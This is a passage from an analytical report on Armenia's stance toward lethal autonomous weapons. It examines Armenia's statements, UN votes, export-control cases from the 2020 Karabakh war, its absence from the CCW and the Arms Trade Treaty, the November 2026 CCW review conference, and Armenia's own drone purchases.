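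One possible reason for the change is the peace process with Azerbaijan, which Mirzoyan praised in the same speech. The dates fit only partly, because Kotanjyan still called for a ban in October 2025, after the two governments made their breakthrough in Washington that August. The silence of April 2026 is weak evidence of a change. Armenia's ambassador also did not mention autonomous weapons in his general statement to the First Committee on 10 October 2025, less than two weeks before Kotanjyan gave the same committee the most detailed account of the policy. Mirzoyan's softer wording is stronger evidence, because he chose to discuss these weapons and left out the ban.

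Armenia did not call for a legally binding treaty in any of these statements. It came closest at the OSCE, where it asked for regulation under existing law "without prejudice to the possibility of lex ferenda", meaning law that states might make in future. In October 2025 Kotanjyan noted that no dedicated international instrument existed, but did not ask for one. Support for a prohibition does not necessarily imply support for a treaty. Humanitarian law already forbids the use of inherently indiscriminate weapons, so states could put the first tier into a political declaration without creating a new obligation.

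Many other governments have been more direct. When the UN Secretary-General asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, 35 of the 58 submissions from states and international groupings clearly supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). Armenia is not on the campaign's list of states that replied. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that governments were still under pressure to open treaty negotiations in November 2026, when a dispute over observers' rights disrupted a conference in Geneva.

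### Armenia's definition and its complaint

In October 2025 Kotanjyan said that lethal autonomous weapons differ from traditional arms because they can identify, select and engage targets "without direct intervention of a human operator". This is close to the Geneva group's description. By this standard, most of the weapons that struck Armenian forces in 2020 were not autonomous. Human crews chose the TB2s' targets, and Mitzer and Oliemans attribute about eight in nine of the confirmed drone kills to TB2s.

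Armenia can fairly reply that its definition is about what a weapon is capable of doing. The Harop can home in on radar without an operator, so it arguably qualifies regardless of how Azerbaijan used it. This would make the OSCE claim partly true.

It helps much less with the damage to homes and cultural sites, which was central to that claim. A Harop homing on radar attacks radar emitters, so it would not home in on a church. Armenia has also described some of these attacks as deliberate. In October 2020 Margaryan accused Azerbaijan of deliberately striking the cathedral in Shusha, and in 2025 its OSCE delegation said civilian losses from "remote-controlled and high-precision weapons" suggested "deliberate and indiscriminate use". People can deliberately send an autonomous weapon into a town, but if they chose the cathedral itself, a person selected the target and the attack falls outside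 Armenia's definition.

A more sympathetic reading is that the delegation used "autonomous" loosely, as diplomats often do, to mean modern weapons that kill from a distance. The harm to people on the ground is the same whether or not the weapon is autonomous. On that reading, however, Armenia's experience supports stricter controls on the sale of all drones. Such controls might have grounded the TB2s, while a ban on weapons that select their own targets would not have.

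### Would limits on transfers have stopped the sales?

Armenia has stated its rule on arms transfers in different forms. At the First Committee, it asked for special care with autonomous weapons, a category that would exclude the TB2 under Armenia's own definition. The rule Mirzoyan stated in February 2026 covers all conventional arms and forbids supplying them where there is a risk of serious misuse. Only this broader rule could have applied to most of Azerbaijan's drones, and it would still have to cover parts as well as finished weapons.

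In May 2020 the Canadian government permitted L3Harris Wescam, a company near Toronto, to export seven camera and targeting systems to Baykar, the Turkish maker of the TB2. According to Nazaretyan's *Bayraktars Over Artsakh* (2021), researchers at Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace institute, recognised the equipment in Azerbaijan's strike videos, and Canada suspended the permits on 5 October, the ninth day of the war. Two weeks later Armenia displayed a downed TB2. Its defence ministry said that Wescam had made the camera in June and that it had been on the drone since September.

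Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, urged other countries to follow Canada. None did during the war, but several companies acted:

- Viasat, an American supplier of communications equipment, announced on 23 October that it had stopped its deliveries.
- Bombardier Recreational Products suspended engine shipments to Turkey on 25 October, after learning that its Austrian subsidiary Rotax had supplied engines used on the TB2.
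- Garmin said on 4 November that the navigation product found in the drones was an ordinary commercial one, and promised to act after an investigation.
- Andair, a British maker of aircraft components, cancelled Baykar's orders in January 2021. The Armenian embassy in London had asked it to do so in November.

All of this came too late to affect the fighting. Azerbaijan had disabled the last fixed missile sites covering Karabakh by 19 October, before any of the companies acted, and its TB2s already had their cameras and engines. Turkey also began replacing the foreign parts. The day after Canada's decision, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency announced mass production of a Turkish camera. Oryx argued that the bans would do little except speed up this replacement.

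The strongest argument for Armenia's rule is that Canada should have applied it in May. Estimates of Azerbaijan's TB2 fleet range from six to more than ten, so seven cameras could have equipped a large part of it. Future Turkish cameras announced in October would not have helped Azerbaijan's air force, which needed cameras in September. But Turkey could have supplied cameras from its own drones, and nobody has shown how many of the seven reached Azerbaijan.

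Checking "the recipient state's record", as Armenia's 2025 paper recommends, might not have led Canada to refuse the sale in May. The buyer was Turkish, so officials would have examined Turkey. They might have refused because Turkey had used TB2s in Syria and Libya, but they would not necessarily have asked about Azerbaijan. Kotanjyan's warning about weapons ending up in the wrong hands mentions terrorists and criminals, not a state that passes equipment to an ally. The rule would work better if it explicitly covered re-export.

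Israel's drone sales would have been harder to restrict. Armenia was already criticising them in 2016, and deliveries were due to continue, according to *Karabakh: A New Theater for Drone Wars?* A joint venture with Aeronautics had been producing drones in Azerbaijan since 2011, so controls on finished aircraft alone would have missed part of the trade. Israel also had strong reasons to sell. Gross notes that Azerbaijan borders Iran and supplied between a quarter and two fifths of Israel's oil.

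The Orbiter affair gave Israeli officials about as specific a warning as an exporter is likely to get, and they restored the licence anyway. Armenia could plausibly answer that publicity stopped those sales for a year and a half, and that an agreed international standard would make them harder to resume. But Armenia leaves the risk assessment to the exporting state, so Israel would have been judging its own customer and Turkey its own ally. The rule had a better chance of restraining countries like Canada, which supplied essential parts and had much less at stake in who won.

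## How Armenia has voted and acted

Armenia voted for all three resolutions on autonomous weapons that the UN General Assembly adopted from 2023 to 2025. The resolutions are not binding, and most countries voted for them. The table compares Armenia's votes with those of Russia, the United States, Azerbaijan and Azerbaijan's two drone suppliers.

### Votes in the General Assembly

| | 78/241 (2023) | 79/62 (2024) | 80/57 (2025) |
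|---|---|---|---|
| For, against, abstaining | 152, 4, 11 | 166, 3, 15 | 164, 6, 7 |
| Armenia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Azerbaijan | Yes or did not vote | Did not vote | Yes or did not vote |
| Turkey | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| Russia | No | No | No |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |

In 2023 the UN General Assembly stressed the urgent need to address the challenges autonomous weapons raise, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. Before that, the First Committee held eleven separate votes on parts of the draft resolution, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The 2024 resolution created a new UN forum to discuss these weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The resulting talks in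 New York were the first to include all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Armenia benefited from their openness to all states because it is outside the CCW.

In its 2025 resolution, the Assembly called on the Geneva group to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* quotes a passage expressing concern about proliferation to "unauthorized recipients". This concern is close to Armenia's worry about transfers, but it would not have covered the 2020 war, because Azerbaijan was an authorised customer, at least for its Israeli weapons.

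A further draft won the support of 163 states in the First Committee in autumn 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Given its record, Armenia probably voted yes again, but its vote is not confirmed. A vote by the full Assembly, which adopted each of the earlier resolutions in December, is also unconfirmed.

Supporting these resolutions is normal, so Armenia's votes are weak evidence of how strongly it feels. Comparing them with the votes of other countries that have reason to fear a stronger neighbour is a little more informative. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states as abstaining. Ukraine had suffered far more drone attacks than Armenia, but it also depended on drones to defend itself. Being attacked with drones therefore does not automatically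 lead a government to support limits on autonomy.

Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, which belong to the same Russian-led military alliance as Armenia, also voted yes in 2024, so Armenia's votes were not a break with Russia. In 2025 the United States switched from yes to no, and Armenia kept voting yes.

### Sponsorship and political commitments

Sponsoring a resolution takes slightly more commitment than voting for it. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the draft that became resolution 80/57, lists 21 opening sponsors, including Kazakhstan and Moldova but not Armenia. Nine days later, Armenia endorsed the two-tier approach in the First Committee. States can add their names later, so the opening list shows only that Armenia was not among the first sponsors. That autumn, Armenia became an additional sponsor of a draft on preventing an arms race in outer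 space, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

Armenia has been more active on military AI in general. In 2024 it co-sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on the subject, which led to a report by the Secretary-General. Armenia wrote its paper on human control for that report. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the resolution as dealing with "the larger picture of AI weaponization". The First Committee passed the sponsors' new version in 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions, and this time the United States joined Russia in voting against.

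Armenia also joined two political commitments. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), which the United States launched, sets out good practices such as legal reviews, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The "Blueprint for Action", from a 2024 summit in Seoul, calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI, including human judgement and control over the use of force. Neither is legally binding or bans a type of weapon, so Armenia could join both without giving up anything its army might want. Both are weaker than the prohibition Armenia called for in 2025.

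The Arms Trade Treaty, a binding agreement in force since 2014, already contains much of what Armenia wants on transfers. It requires members to assess the risk that a buyer will use conventional arms to commit serious violations of humanitarian law, and to refuse the sale if that risk is overriding. Foreign Minister Mirzoyan's rule of February 2026 is similar. However, Armenia had not joined the treaty as of 2025.

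Joining the Arms Trade Treaty would not have prevented the sales to Azerbaijan. Israel and Turkey have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Canada was already a member when it approved the camera exports of May 2020. But Armenia can join without the agreement of Russia, the United States or any other country. Its absence from the treaty is harder to reconcile with its statements than anything in its voting record.

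### Outside the Geneva convention

Neither Armenia nor Azerbaijan is a party to the CCW. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list last updated in March 2025 by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), includes both among the states that are not parties and counts 128 that are. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gave the same total in November 2026, which suggests that neither had joined since. Turkey, Israel, Russia and the United States are all parties.

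A state joins by depositing an instrument of accession with the Secretary-General. It must also accept at least two of the convention's five protocols, which cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

Armenia may be staying out of the CCW because Azerbaijan has not joined. Armenia has said that it will not join the separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines until Azerbaijan does, and one of the CCW's protocols also restricts mines. This would explain Armenia's absence only in part, because a state can join the CCW without accepting that protocol. The argument for staying out also gets weaker as the peace process advances, since the two governments could agree to join at the same time.

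States outside the convention can attend as observers. In a briefing to the New York talks, the Dutch chair of the Group of Governmental Experts told these states they were "most welcome" to attend, "or even better, accede" (Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). He also consulted observers about the draft text, and introduced his latest changes at an online meeting for them in January 2026 (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). According to the United Nations transcript, he held two rounds of consultations with the parties that June and a separate one with observers.

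Observers such as Armenia cannot block a decision, and the parties can send them out of the room. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* recounts a 2023 session at which observers had to leave while the parties discussed the draft report. The parties also discussed behind closed doors the expert group's new mandate, which set its task for the next three years, so Armenia had no part in deciding whether transfers would be on the agenda.

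Armenia has used its observer status at least once. The CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) lists Armenia and Azerbaijan among five observer delegations at a one-day meeting in November 2025. The meeting had no general debate, but delegations could submit papers. Angola, Kiribati and Thailand, which are also outside the convention, joined a paper submitted on behalf of 44 states. Armenia is not named on any of the 19 papers from the meeting.

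It is less clear whether Armenia has spoken in the expert group. Armenia's Permanent Mission to the UN (2025) said that it continued "to closely follow" the group's discussions and recognised "tangible progress" there, but it said this to the First Committee in New York. Armenia has only observer status at the Conference on Disarmament, as Mirzoyan noted in the speech published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Armenia.

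### The review conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do after the expert group's report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on new rules. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries backed the proposal, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. Because the convention decides by consensus, those three could block a binding outcome.

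Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the wording weakened. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, supporters of a treaty first offered a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption. At about two in the morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal force undecided.

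Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, calls the result a setback. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass might be half empty. The parties now have a deadline and an agreed task, but the dropped phrase, "prohibitions and restrictions", more or less described the two-tier approach. They could still adopt that approach by 2028, but the mandate does not require them to try.

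A protocol would not bind Armenia unless Armenia joined the convention and then accepted the protocol. The same applies to Azerbaijan, so even a strong protocol might not bind the army that attacked in 2020, but it could bind Turkey and Israel, which made the weapons, if they accepted it. If the instrument were a political declaration instead, Armenia could probably endorse it without joining a treaty, as it did with the two commitments on military AI.

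Azerbaijan's suppliers therefore take part in the talks, and each can veto a rule on transfers, while Armenia can only comment. This is a strong reason for Armenia to join the convention. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers forbids parties to transfer those weapons, and its amended protocol on mines limits who may receive them. As a party, Armenia could cite these precedents to propose a similar clause for autonomous weapons, and it would take part in the final negotiations.

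The case against joining is that a veto helps a state block a text much more than improve it. Armenia could block an instrument without a transfer clause, but Israel or Turkey could block one that had it. A small state that held up the only agreed process would also annoy the governments that most agree with it. Membership would give Armenia a better chance of being heard, but probably not much more.

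Armenia has the same vote as every other state in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Løvold expects governments that are serious about a treaty to look outside the CCW. If they turn to the Assembly, they would need a majority to open negotiations, and Armenia would have to decide whether to support a treaty as well as a prohibition. So far it has voted yes without having to make that choice.

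### Armenia's own drones

Since the war, Armenia has looked abroad for better aircraft than its own HRESH loitering munition and light reconnaissance drones. On a visit to Yerevan in February 2026, US Vice President JD Vance announced an $11 million sale of V-BAT surveillance drones. The V-BAT takes off and lands vertically. Its American maker, Shield AI, specialises in software that lets aircraft fly without satellite navigation.

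Neither the HRESH nor the V-BAT conflicts with the position Armenia gave the First Committee. Autonomous navigation does not make the V-BAT an autonomous weapon, and the drone is unarmed. If an operator chooses the HRESH's target by camera, the HRESH is comparable to a Harop steered by its operator. Armenia would have a problem if it fitted a loitering munition with software that picked out vehicles by itself, or connected such software on a surveillance drone directly to a weapon. Even then, the two-tier approach would require a ban only if the weapon could not be used lawfully.

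Armenia's OSCE statement of February 2025 is harder to reconcile with its own conduct, because in it Armenia classified drones of every kind as autonomous weapons. By that definition, Armenia owned autonomous weapons when it complained about them, and it agreed to buy more a year later. Armenia could resolve the inconsistency most simply by dropping the broad definition, but most of its complaint about the 2020 war depends on it.

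Armenia's best reply is that it has never asked for a ban on drones. It wants responsible transfers and human control over the use of force. According to Alpha News' *Armenia places strong emphasis on responsibility of states* (2026), Mirzoyan demanded "meaningful human control" over the development and deployment of military AI as well as its use. A country can hold these views and still buy drones, just as it can buy artillery and object to its use against towns. Armenia has also had an obvious need for drones since the 2020 war.

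The reply commits Armenia to accepting the same scrutiny when it buys weapons. Exporters would have to examine Armenia's record too, and Azerbaijan, which has protested against French arms sales to Armenia, could cite that requirement when objecting to such sales. Armenia would also have to examine its own customers' records if its companies sold the HRESH or anything like it abroad.
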